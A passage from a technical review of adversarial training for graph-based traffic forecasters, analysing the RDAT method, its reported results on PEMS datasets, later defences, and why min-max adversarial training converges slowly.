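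The second part, the decoder, picks the sensors one by one. At each step it compares every sensor with the average state of the network and the state of the last sensor picked, rules out those already in the set, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of the whole sequence of picks is

$$p_\phi(\Omega \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{\eta} p_\phi(\omega_k \mid x, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_{k-1}),$$

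where $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th sensor picked and $\phi$ stands for the policy network's weights. Picking in sequence allows one choice to influence the next, which a ranking can't do. The influence is fairly limited, because apart from the ban on repeats the decoder sees only the most recent pick.

### Scoring a choice with random noise

Training the policy requires a measure of how much damage an attack on each set of sensors can do. Because running PGD on every candidate set would be slow, Liu and colleagues add uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to the readings of the chosen sensors and record the forecaster's MSE, which takes a single forward pass.

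A policy that learns from noise will tend to underrate sensors whose influence is spread over many time steps. For a linear forecaster with weights $w_i$ on a sensor's readings, independent noise on each reading raises the expected squared error by $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{3}\sum_i w_i^2$, while the worst perturbation shifts the forecast by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose one sensor has a weight of 0.6 on its latest reading and zero on the rest, and another has a weight of 0.1 on each of its 12 readings. Noise on the first sensor raises the expected squared error three times as much as noise on the second, since the sums of squares are 0.36 and 0.12. But PGD can shift the forecast by $1.2\,\epsilon$ through the second sensor and only $0.6\,\epsilon$ through the first.

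### A reward measured against a baseline

The policy learns by REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning that needs only the value of the loss and not its slope. The trainer draws a set from the policy, computes a reward $r$, and moves the weights $\phi$ along

$$(r + c)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\Omega \mid x),$$

where $c$ is a constant. A large reward makes the drawn set more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

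The obvious reward is the forecaster's loss on the noisy window. But the forecaster is training at the same time, so its loss falls even if the policy's choices get better. A poor set early in training can earn a higher reward than an excellent set later on. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that a simple baseline selector causes on the same window:

$$r(\Omega) = L(\Omega) - L(\Omega_{\text{baseline}}).$$

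In practice, the baseline is the saliency ranking, although it could be random selection. With the saliency baseline, the reward is positive only when attacking the policy's chosen sensors does more damage than attacking the most salient ones.

To see what the subtraction does, suppose the policy chooses between sets A and B with equal probability, and a single parameter controls the odds. Drawing A moves the parameter by half the reward, and drawing B moves it by minus half the reward. Early in training the losses are 42 for A and 40 for B, so using the raw loss as the reward moves the parameter by $+21$ or $-20$, depending on the draw. The average is $+0.5$, in favour of A, but it may take thousands of draws to distinguish that average from noise. Subtracting a baseline loss of 41 makes the rewards $+1$ and $-1$, and either draw then moves the parameter by $+0.5$.

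Updates based on the raw loss therefore point in the right direction on average throughout training. Their main faults are noise and a step size that depends on how far the forecaster's training has progressed. When the losses have fallen to 12 and 10, the raw steps are $+6$ and $-5$, while subtracting a baseline of 11 still gives $+0.5$ for both. But if the forecaster becomes ten times less vulnerable and the losses fall to 4.2 and 4.0, the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.2, and the policy's feedback weakens accordingly, even with a baseline.

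### Freezing the policy for the second stage

In the first stage, the policy and a forecaster train together. Each round begins with several policy updates, up to 30 in the experiments. The policy then picks sensors, PGD perturbs their readings using the forecaster's gradient and the true future values, and the forecaster trains on the perturbed readings.

The second stage starts again with a new forecaster and a frozen policy, which avoids the computation needed for policy updates. The policy still selects different sensors for different windows, and PGD still computes fresh values against the current weights. RDAT is therefore standard adversarial training, except that a fixed surrogate trained with a different forecaster chooses the locations. Because PGD recomputes the values, the new forecaster can't simply cancel a fixed pattern of changes, as it could if the surrogate also supplied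 them. It could, however, become robust at the sensors the frozen policy selects most often and stay vulnerable at the others. Liu and colleagues want every sensor to have a fair chance of selection, but the reward includes nothing that encourages this.

### Forgetting and self-distillation

Since the perturbed sensors keep changing, the forecaster may lose its robustness to earlier sets while it adapts to the latest one. Liu and colleagues call this the "forgetting issue". Their remedy is *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the forecaster from the previous epoch acts as a teacher. The loss in the second stage is

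$$\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - y\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{prev}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

with $\alpha = 0.4$. The first term is the usual adversarial loss. The second keeps the forecast on the perturbed window close to the one that the teacher made on the clean window.

Completing the square shows that the two terms together are equivalent to training on a blended target,

$$\frac{y + \alpha f_{\text{prev}}(x)}{1+\alpha},$$

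which at $\alpha = 0.4$ is 71% true future and 29% teacher's forecast. If the true speed was 60 mph and the teacher predicted 57, the forecaster trains towards about 59.1. Blending makes the targets less erratic, because the teacher's forecast leaves out most of the unpredictable variation in real traffic. But the teacher never sees a perturbed window in this formula, so it passes on very little direct information about earlier attacks.

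Self-distillation reduced the spread of results between training runs by 60% on PEMS-BAY and 27% on PEMS-D4, a dataset of traffic flow from 307 Californian sensors. The sentence in the paper that gives these figures has the comparison backwards. With five runs per method, the first figure is of borderline statistical significance and the second could easily be chance. Neither figure measures forgetting, which would require attacking the finished forecaster at the sensors it trained on in early epochs and checking whether it had got worse there.

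### Why perturb so few sensors

Liu and colleagues found that perturbing fewer sensors in training made forecasters more robust, although they had expected that perturbing more would protect more of the network. The training loss was unstable when they perturbed a random 80% of the sensors at each step, and much steadier at 10%. Forecasters trained with smaller shares perturbed also had lower errors under test attacks of the same strength.

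They attribute this to overfitting, in which the forecaster adapts too closely to the sensors perturbed in training. An unsteady training loss is weak evidence for that, since overfitting normally shows up as a low training loss and a high test loss. A simpler explanation is that the task is far harder when 80% of the sensors are perturbed. The forecaster can make up for a few false readings by relying on the other sensors, but few accurate readings remain when four-fifths of them are badly wrong. It would then do best by predicting something close to the average, which would make it less accurate on clean data and under weaker attacks.

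### Results on PEMS-BAY and PEMS-D4

All the defended models trained on attacks against 10% of the sensors, but at test time white-box PGD altered 20%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Graph WaveNet's MAE over five runs. PEMS-BAY errors are in miles per hour and PEMS-D4 errors in vehicles per five minutes. "Ordinary" adversarial training here perturbs random sensors. TRADE balances clean against adversarial error, and GraphAT is adversarial training designed for graphs.

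| Training | PEMS-BAY, clean | PEMS-BAY, random sensors | PEMS-BAY, salient sensors | PEMS-D4, clean | PEMS-D4, random sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.78 ± 0.05 | 6.42 ± 0.82 | 7.82 ± 0.74 | 22.4 ± 0.5 | 84.8 ± 8.1 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 1.89 ± 0.15 | 2.19 ± 0.15 | 2.20 ± 0.15 | 23.7 ± 1.0 | 26.2 ± 1.3 |
| Adversarial, salient sensors | 1.94 ± 0.13 | 2.19 ± 0.12 | 2.23 ± 0.15 | 24.7 ± 2.5 | 27.8 ± 2.4 |
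| TRADE | 1.82 ± 0.17 | 2.36 ± 0.32 | 2.94 ± 0.65 | 22.2 ± 1.1 | 30.1 ± 1.6 |
| GraphAT | 2.02 ± 0.31 | 2.35 ± 0.39 | 2.32 ± 0.37 | 24.2 ± 2.6 | 26.6 ± 1.8 |
| RDAT | 1.80 ± 0.08 | 2.02 ± 0.06 | 2.09 ± 0.07 | 24.4 ± 1.7 | 25.7 ± 1.0 |

Every kind of adversarial training removed most of the damage from attacks. On PEMS-BAY, with random sensors attacked, ordinary adversarial training cut the error from 6.42 to 2.19, and RDAT cut it by a further 0.17. RDAT's error on clean data was also 0.09 lower, so about half of that further gain was present without any attack.

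A gain of 0.17 is borderline given the spread between runs. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a difference this large would be about 6% by a standard test. On PEMS-D4 the gain is 0.5 vehicles, which is less than either method's standard deviation and could well be chance. The set-up also affects the error more than the choice of method does. Under attacks on random sensors in PEMS-BAY, ordinary adversarial training had an error of 2.54 in the 2022 study, 0.35 higher than in the 2023 paper, and that difference is about twice RDAT's gain.

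In one PEMS-BAY test, where the attack altered the most salient sensors, GraphAT had a lower RMSE than RDAT (4.38 against 4.45) but a higher MAE, which suggests that it made fewer very large errors but more moderate ones. The difference in RMSE is only half of either method's standard deviation, so it is weak evidence against RDAT. Most of RDAT's wins over its closest rivals are also too small, relative to the standard deviations, to show much.

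In the ablation, choosing the same well-connected sensors every time worked much worse than varying them, presumably because the other sensors never took part in the training. The learned policy did better than random selection, and adding self-distillation improved it further. Liu and colleagues didn't combine random selection with self-distillation, so it is hard to tell whether the full method needs a policy network. Selecting by saliency, the other informed method, did no better than random selection on PEMS-BAY and worse on PEMS-D4.

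RDAT had the lowest error in further tests where 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the sensors were attacked. At 100%, it improved on the other defences by 14% on PEMS-BAY and 3% on PEMS-D4. The attacker doesn't choose between sensors when all of them are attacked, so RDAT's lead at 100% can't come from anticipating that choice.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data more, and improved accuracy under attack less, with two other forecasters on PEMS-D4. Without a defence, ASTGCN had an error of 27.3 on clean data and 111.9 under attack on random sensors, and STGCN had errors of 27.9 and 88.6.

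| Forecaster | Training | Clean | Random sensors | Salient sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTGCN | Ordinary adversarial | 34.7 ± 1.8 | 60.9 ± 3.6 | 69.6 ± 3.5 |
| ASTGCN | RDAT | 35.0 ± 3.9 | 57.2 ± 4.5 | 71.8 ± 4.9 |
| STGCN | Ordinary adversarial | 33.3 ± 3.9 | 39.8 ± 5.6 | 50.6 ± 11.2 |
| STGCN | RDAT | 34.3 ± 5.9 | 41.5 ± 10.2 | 45.0 ± 9.9 |

RDAT did better in two of the four comparisons under attack and worse in the other two, but the spread could explain all four differences. It raised clean error by 28% on ASTGCN and 23% on STGCN, but on Graph WaveNet by only 1% with PEMS-BAY and 9% with PEMS-D4. Liu and colleagues suggest that Graph WaveNet does better because it learns the relations between sensors from the data, so it can give less weight to vulnerable sensors.

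### A very large budget

Liu and colleagues kept the budget from their 2022 study, 0.5 on data rescaled from 0 to 1. If the highest speed in the data is 80 mph, the attacker can change any reading at a chosen sensor by up to 40 mph. Lowering a reading from 65 mph to 25 mph imitates a traffic jam, but raising it to 105 mph produces a speed that a simple range check would reject.

RDAT's average error rises by only 0.22 mph under such an attack, which is surprisingly little, although the other 80% of sensors are intact. Even if the whole rise fell on the altered sensors, their average error would rise by only 1.1 mph. The forecaster may have learned to recognise and ignore readings that jump by half the range. That would be useful, but it would not protect against smaller or smoother changes within the same budget, which PGD is unlikely to produce.

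The attack also took only five steps of 0.1, so a reading could reach the edge of the budget only if all five steps moved it in the same direction. In Zhang's experiments with a comparable attack on several traffic forecasters, the damage kept growing for 20 to 40 steps.

### Traffic defences since RDAT

Some recent papers use adversarial training more to handle faulty data than to resist attackers. Liu, Jia and colleagues, in *SAFER-predictor* (2025), first train a traffic forecaster on clean data and then fine-tune it with sparse adversarial training. They report steadier accuracy with missing and noisy readings, and derive an upper bound on the prediction error at given noise levels. Lin, Lai and colleagues, in *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025), found that adversarial training made their forecaster only slightly more robust to random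 noise and had no clear effect when readings were missing.

Selecting sensors by gradient causes a problem when most of the data are zeros, as in records of road accidents. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (Bai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that places with accidents tend to have smaller gradients, so selecting by gradient mostly picks places without any. On New York data, adversarial training with this selection lowered the share of accidents that the model found on clean inputs from 34.0% to 31.9%, compared with no defense, but raised the share found under attack from 27.4% to 31.0%.

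The paper's method, MinGRE, learns to reweight the gradients before selecting which places to attack, so that it picks places with accidents more often. It also adds a loss that separates places with accidents more clearly from those without. MinGRE found 34.0% of accidents both with and without the attack, and on Chicago data it found 20.632% in both cases. The attack's lack of effect may mean the model is very robust, but it can also be a symptom of gradient masking. Testing the model on perturbations computed on a different model would help to tell which.

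Zhang's 2026 paper is the most direct challenge to RDAT, arguing that average error across the whole network hides the attacks that matter most. An attacker who wants to divert traffic from one road needs to distort only a few forecasts, and an extra error of 20 mph at five of 325 sensors raises the average by just 0.3 mph. Zhang's attack alters readings from a stretch of five sensors and their immediate neighbours to make the model forecast a false traffic jam. Penalties keep the false readings smooth over time and consistent with those nearby.

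Zhang tested five forecasters on three datasets and measured the error at the five target sensors. Compared with no defence, RDAT increased the error in five of the 15 cases, lowered it by 3% to 7% in another five, and lowered it by 14% to 63% in the rest. Zhang's description of RDAT as "nearly useless" against this attack fits most of these cases but not all. RDAT also beat both of Zhang's own defences when protecting the STTN forecaster on PEMS-D4. The comparison also puts RDAT at a disadvantage, because this attack has no cap on the size of each change. Some of the errors, such as an average of 105 mph on Los Angeles speed data, mean that the forecaster was predicting physically impossible speeds. Limiting its output to a plausible range would have reduced these errors.

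Zhang's alternative, VetTraffic, adds a detector for suspicious sensors. The detector compares each reading with those upstream and downstream, checks for unnatural changes over time, and passes a suspicion score to the forecaster as an extra input. The forecaster has already been adversarially trained on the congestion-shaped attack and stays frozen while the detector trains. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the error at the target sensors was 41.1 mph with no defence, 39.7 with RDAT, 14.3 after training on the congestion-shaped attack, and 11.9 with the detector added. Most of the improvement came from training on the congestion-shaped attack, and the remaining error was still about six times the clean error of 1.9 mph.

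## Why adversarial training converges slowly

RDAT's training loss became unstable when the attacker perturbed most of the sensors, and the mini-max defence made one forecaster less robust than it was with no defence. Slow convergence could explain both results, but the term covers four problems with different causes. Each training step may take more computation, training may need more steps to reach a given loss, or it may never converge. The fourth problem is *robust overfitting*, where robustness on new data gets worse while the training loss is still falling.

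### Time per step and number of steps

With a $K$-step attack, each training step takes about $K+1$ forward and backward passes instead of one, but the slowdown in seconds can be smaller. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed an image classifier at 123.85 seconds per epoch with 20-step PGD and 19.25 seconds without. An epoch with the attack therefore took 6.4 times as long, rather than 21 times, perhaps because loading and preparing the images takes up much of an ordinary epoch.

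Adversarial training takes even longer if it also needs more steps. Tramèr and colleagues trained for 280 epochs instead of 187 when they added frozen networks as attackers. If each epoch takes 6.4 times as long and there are 1.5 times as many epochs, training takes almost ten times as long.

Comparable timings for forecasters are hard to find. The hundredfold increase in computation for Heinrich and colleagues' training on wind power is measured in passes, not hours or epochs. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), which studies attacks on a financial forecaster, calls adversarial training "not a trivial or necessarily feasible task" for its model and leaves it to future work. The obstacle seems to be one of the model's input features, so this isn't evidence of slow convergence either.

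### Jumps in the worst perturbation

Adversarial training updates the weights as if the perturbation were fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that the resulting gradient still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the perturbation is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly for their networks, but their worst-case training loss still fell consistently.

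Adversarial training can converge slowly when two perturbations are tied for the worst. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) explains that the worst-case loss is guaranteed to be differentiable only where a single perturbation is the worst. At a tie, a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is the worst and make the gradient jump.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, put a limit on the size of the jump. For any two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

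$$\|G(\theta_1) - G(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; 2\epsilon L_{\theta x} + L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

Here $G(\theta)$ is the gradient of the average worst-case loss. The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it changes with the input. In ordinary training $\epsilon$ is zero, so nearby weight settings must have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training the term $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ remains however close the settings are, because the worst perturbation can move from one end of the permitted range to the other, a distance of $2\epsilon$.

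A forecaster that reads a single value shows how this happens. Let it predict $\hat y = wx$, with residual $r = wx - y$. The attacker can move $x$ by $\epsilon$ in either direction, so the worst-case squared error is $(|r| + \epsilon|w|)^2$, and its slope is

$$2\,\big(|r| + \epsilon|w|\big)\big(x\operatorname{sign}(r) + \epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)\big).$$

As $w$ passes through zero, the last term switches from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ and the slope jumps by $4\epsilon|r|$. This jump equals the extra term in the bound, since $L_{\theta x}$ is $2|r|$ at that point. It occurs because the most harmful change to the reading switches between raising and lowering it when $w$ changes sign.

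The slope of the worst-case loss also jumps by $4\epsilon|wx|$ where the forecast is exactly right, which can prevent training from converging. For example, when $x = 1$, $y = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the clean and worst-case losses are both lowest at $w = 0.9$. The slope of the clean loss shrinks to zero there, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step. But the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from $-0.16$ to $0.20$, so gradient descent keeps moving $w$ back and forth between about 0.88 and 0.92 unless the trainer reduces the step size.

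Over many windows the average worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\epsilon|w|\,\mathbb{E}|r| + \epsilon^2 w^2.$$

The kinks at perfect forecasts occur at different weights for different windows, so they mostly average out over a large training set, though they add noise to the gradient of a small batch. The kink at $w=0$ is in the same place for every window, so it does not average out. It acts as a penalty on $|w|$, like the one the lasso uses to set unimportant weights to exactly zero. With 96 readings in the window, many weights probably belong near zero, and gradient steps will keep moving them back and forth across it.

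With a large budget, the penalty can outweigh the benefit of using a reading at all. If the reading and the target are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best weight is zero whenever their correlation is below about $0.8\,\epsilon$. At a budget of half a standard deviation, a forecaster with one reading should therefore ignore it if the correlation is below about 0.4. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that a large enough budget similarly makes a constant output optimal for linear classifiers.

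Ties can also make a training step increase the worst-case loss. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an earlier result that this can happen when the step follows the gradient at one of several worst perturbations. If $x$ is changed to 0.05 in the one-reading example and everything else stays the same, the worst-case loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where every perturbation gives the same loss. If the trainer uses $\delta = 0.1$ there, gradient descent raises $w$, which increases the loss at $\delta = -0.1$ and therefore the worst-case loss.

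A fixed surrogate avoids these jumps. Its perturbations don't depend on the forecaster's weights, so the $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ term disappears and training becomes ordinary minimisation on perturbed data. A falling training loss is then weak evidence that the worst-case loss is also falling.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues tracked the gradients of a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training, the gradient was almost zero by the last 2,000 steps. In adversarial training, it stayed large, and was larger for bigger perturbation budgets, so the weights were still changing when training stopped.

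They also tested whether jumps in the perturbations were responsible. They moved the trained weights a short distance in opposite directions and compared the perturbations PGD found at each end. Along the direction in which the loss curved most, the perturbations differed greatly and the error under attack rose sharply. Along random directions, the perturbations and the error barely changed. These results fit the theory well, although the networks' activation functions don't meet its smoothness assumptions.

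The theorem on stochastic gradient descent is weaker evidence because it only limits how often large gradients occur and doesn't prove that they occur at all. According to the theorem, late in training the gradient exceeds $4\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ less than a third of the time and $10\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ less than 5% of the time.

Large budgets also slow the start of training. In the first 2,000 steps, a larger budget gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed close to their random starting values. Part of the reason may be "dead" neurons, which output zero for every input, so perturbing the input does not affect them. If every neuron in a layer dies, the network's output is constant and the layers before it stop learning. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found this more often in small networks.

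Adversarial training can stall even when good weights exist, because gradient descent may fail to reach them from a random start. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained classifiers of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. From random weights, the training loss barely fell at attack budgets above about 0.35. From weights already trained at a budget of 0.3, five more epochs gave 90% accuracy under attack at 0.4. Starting from weights produced by ordinary training did not help.

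A falling loss can also be misleading. Shaeiri and colleagues also got networks to train at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker could turn every pixel the same grey and leave nothing to recognise, so the attack used in training must have missed the worst perturbations. The traffic and mini-max studies used similarly large budgets but left some of the sensors or series intact, so their forecasters could still learn from those.

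### Circling between two learners

When the attacker is itself a model that learns, each side keeps adjusting to the other's last move, and the two can go round in circles. In the standard example, one player chooses $\theta$ to make the product $\theta\varphi$ small and the other chooses $\varphi$ to make it large. The solution is $\theta = \varphi = 0$. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

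$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\varphi, \qquad \varphi' = \varphi + \eta\theta,$$

the squared distance from the solution is multiplied by $1+\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by 0.5% per step and by 64% in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this down but never reverse it.

Alternating updates stop the growth. The second player now responds to the first player's new position, so $\varphi' = \varphi + \eta\theta'$, and $\theta^2 + \varphi^2 - \eta\theta\varphi$ stays constant. Starting from $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the solution stays within 3% of 1, so the players orbit the solution without reaching it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves the same contrast for *bilinear* games, in which the loss is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

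The average of all past positions approaches the solution under alternating updates. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) shows that the average's distance from the solution after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies the same rate. Averaging is less useful for a neural network, because the average of two good sets of weights may perform poorly.

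Such a product can appear in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster gives weight $\theta$ to an irrelevant series, the attacker has learned to shift that series by $\varphi$, and the forecast is otherwise too high by $m$ on average. The mean squared error then contains the term $2m\theta\varphi$. The irrelevant series also adds noise to the forecast, which creates a penalty proportional to $\theta^2$. This penalty damps the circling, so training might spiral slowly inwards instead of orbiting.

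PGD against the current forecaster is less prone to circling, because the attacker starts afresh on each batch and finishes its search before the forecaster is updated. The mini-max defence's sparse layer and RDAT's policy network are more prone to it because they keep their weights between rounds. *Targeted Manipulation* uses a GAN as its attack generator and lists the GAN's unstable training as a significant unsolved problem.

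Adversarial training can succeed even if the attacker never settles. In *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms*, Dou and Li (2021) trained GANs on two sets of small images with Adam, the usual optimiser. The generator produced good images and its gradient shrank to almost zero, although the discriminator's gradient stayed high. A developer who trains an attacker alongside a forecaster keeps only the forecaster, so the relevant test is whether the forecaster's error under fresh attacks has stopped improving.

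### Inexact attacks

PGD stops after a fixed number of steps, so it usually gives the trainer something short of the worst perturbation, and therefore a gradient that is wrong in a systematic way. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure of how far short it falls, the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC). If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the perturbed window,

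$$\text{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta^\top g.$$

The first term is the most that any permitted perturbation could increase the loss if the loss were linear with slope $g$, and the second is how much the current perturbation would increase it under the same assumption. FOSC is zero when every reading has moved by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, or when the gradient is zero.

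On CIFAR-10, images with a lower FOSC were more damaging. In a 120-epoch run, FOSC was lowest at epoch 10 and much higher at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD solved the inner problem best when the network was still poor. This early precision seemed to do harm. When Wang and colleagues used single-step attacks for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust, and the share of late training images with a FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

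They also prove that inexact attacks leave a floor under the training error. If every perturbation has a FOSC of at most $c$, then after $T$ steps

$$\text{average squared gradient} \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\, c}{\mu}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradients, $L$ the smoothness of the worst-case loss, and $\Delta$ how far the starting loss is above its minimum. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term but doesn't change the second, which shrinks only if the attack improves.

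The constant $\mu$ comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, and so has a single maximum. Forecasters may not meet this assumption. For a linear forecaster, the squared error $(r + w^\top\delta)^2$ is convex in $\delta$, with high points at opposite corners of the permitted region, and PGD can climb to the lower one.

In the earlier two-reading example, the forecaster predicts 91.2, the true value is 92 and the budget is 2. The table shows the FOSC values for four perturbations.

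| Perturbation | Forecast | Size of error | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2, -2)$, the worst | 89.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| $(2, 2)$, the opposite corner | 93.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| $(2, -2)$, from the surrogate | 91.8 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| $(2, -1.33)$, which corrects the forecast | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |

FOSC gives the same perfect score to the worst perturbation and the harmless one. When PGD starts from a random point in the permitted region, it reaches the wrong corner about 17% of the time. The harmless perturbation also gives a weight gradient of zero, so the forecaster learns nothing from that window. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same failure in general terms, where a wrong inner solution stops gradient descent. For forecasters, FOSC is therefore useful only alongside the loss, and several random starts are safer than one.

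FOSC could still be a useful check on a surrogate attacker. Its ratio to $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ ranges from 0, when the perturbation pushes every reading in the harmful direction, to 2, when it pushes every reading in the helpful direction. A ratio of 1 means the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss. The ratio is 1 when training moves the forecaster's weights to $(0.45, 0.45)$ and so cancels the surrogate's attack. The developer could treat a rise towards 1 during training as a warning that the forecaster is learning to cancel the attack.

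### Convergence rates

Theorists measure convergence by the number of gradient evaluations needed to reduce the gradient of the worst-case loss to a small size $\tau$. Where that loss has kinks, they use a smoothed version. For an ordinary smooth loss, the number grows as $\tau^{-2}$, so halving $\tau$ takes four times as many evaluations.

Min-max problems take longer to solve than ordinary minimization, and how much longer depends on how the loss varies with the attacker's perturbation. Boţ and Böhm (2022), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, give convergence rates for alternating updates when the loss is concave in the perturbation. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, prove that the basic method cannot improve on its slow rate. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for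 Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition instead of concavity. Under this condition, the attacker's gradient is large whenever the loss is far from its maximum, so the attacker can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

| Attacker's problem | Method | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | Gradient descent | $\tau^{-2}$ | $\tau^{-4}$ | Standard result |
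| Strongly concave | Descent-ascent | $\kappa^2\tau^{-2}$ | $\kappa^3\tau^{-4}$ | Boţ and Böhm |
| PŁ | Descent-ascent | $\kappa^2\tau^{-2}$ | $\kappa^4\tau^{-4}$ | Ha |
| Concave | Descent-ascent | $\tau^{-6}$ | $\tau^{-8}$ | Boţ and Böhm |
| Concave | Descent-ascent with smoothing | $\tau^{-4}$ | – | Li and colleagues |

In descent-ascent, the forecaster and the attacker each take one gradient step per round, with larger steps for the attacker. The condition number $\kappa$ is large when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With exact gradients, halving the tolerance $\tau$ takes four times the work if the attacker's objective is strongly concave, but 64 times if it is only concave.

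Ha's paper also shows that the attacker's steps must be larger than the forecaster's by a factor of order $\kappa^2$, which is about a hundred for a $\kappa$ of 10, ignoring constants. With a ratio of smaller order, training can fail to reach a stationary point even when the gradients are exact. A much larger ratio slows the forecaster down. The mini-max defence's pseudocode does not specify the balance between the two sides, and this result suggests that the omission could matter a great deal.

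Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, found a similar gap with noisy gradients. Their bound on the squared gradient falls as $T^{-1/3}$ over $T$ steps, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for ordinary training, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100. Their adversary only reweights groups of training data, which is a much easier problem than perturbing a forecaster's input.

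Neural networks generally meet none of these conditions. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that without them, finding even an approximate local solution to a min-max problem can take exponentially many gradient evaluations. The proof covers problems in which one player's choice restricts the other's, so it doesn't directly apply to adversarial training, where the attacker's budget doesn't depend on the model's weights.

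Two papers closed that gap. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that the problem stays hard when each player has separate limits. It belongs with problems such as finding Nash equilibria, which always have a solution but no known fast method. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved that the number of evaluations any method needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the goal is only a point where neither player can gain much by a small move.

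Bernasconi and Castiglioni trace the difficulty to the lack of a single quantity that must fall with each step. In ordinary training, each small enough step lowers the loss, so the weights cannot return to earlier values. In a min-max game, one player's progress undoes the other's, and training can cycle.

These results are about the worst case among smooth problems. They rule out a general guarantee, but a particular forecaster may still train well, as the networks of Mądry and colleagues did.

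*Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) shows that training recovers the ordinary $\tau^{-2}$ rate if the attacker's permitted region is no wider than about $\tau$. If the attacker can change each of 96 readings by up to $\epsilon$, the region is about $20\epsilon$ wide from corner to corner, so $\epsilon$ can be at most about $\tau/20$. An attacker that weak barely affects the gradient, so the result is of little use for the larger budgets common in forecasting papers.

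Reaching a stationary point may not be enough either, because the point may not minimise the worst case. Ostrovskii and colleagues give the example $f(x, y) = xy - y^3/3$, where the model picks $x$ to lower $f$ and the attacker picks $y$ between $-2$ and 2 to raise it. The only point where neither player can improve by following its gradient is $(0, 0)$. But if $x = 0$, the attacker can switch to $y = -2$ and raise $f$ to 8/3, whereas at $x = 1$ the worst case is only 2/3. A method that searches for a balance between the players would therefore settle on a worst case four times as high as necessary. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) also distinguishes between finding a balance and minimising the worst case, with adversarial training as its first example.

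### Causes peculiar to forecasting

Forecasters have three other features that should slow adversarial training. We lack direct measurements of how these features affect training speed, so the argument for each is based on arithmetic.

**Rolled-out forecasts.** Some forecasters predict one step, feed the prediction back in, and repeat. If each step multiplies the last value by $a$, a perturbation of $\epsilon$ shifts the forecast 24 steps ahead by $a^{24}\epsilon$, which is $0.29\,\epsilon$ for $a = 0.95$, $\epsilon$ for $a = 1$ and $3.2\,\epsilon$ for $a = 1.05$. A small weight update can therefore multiply the worst-case error, and a step size that suits one stage of training may be far too large at another. Anand and Pappas found the same exponential growth in their bounds for unstable models. Forecasters that predict the whole horizon at once avoid this problem.

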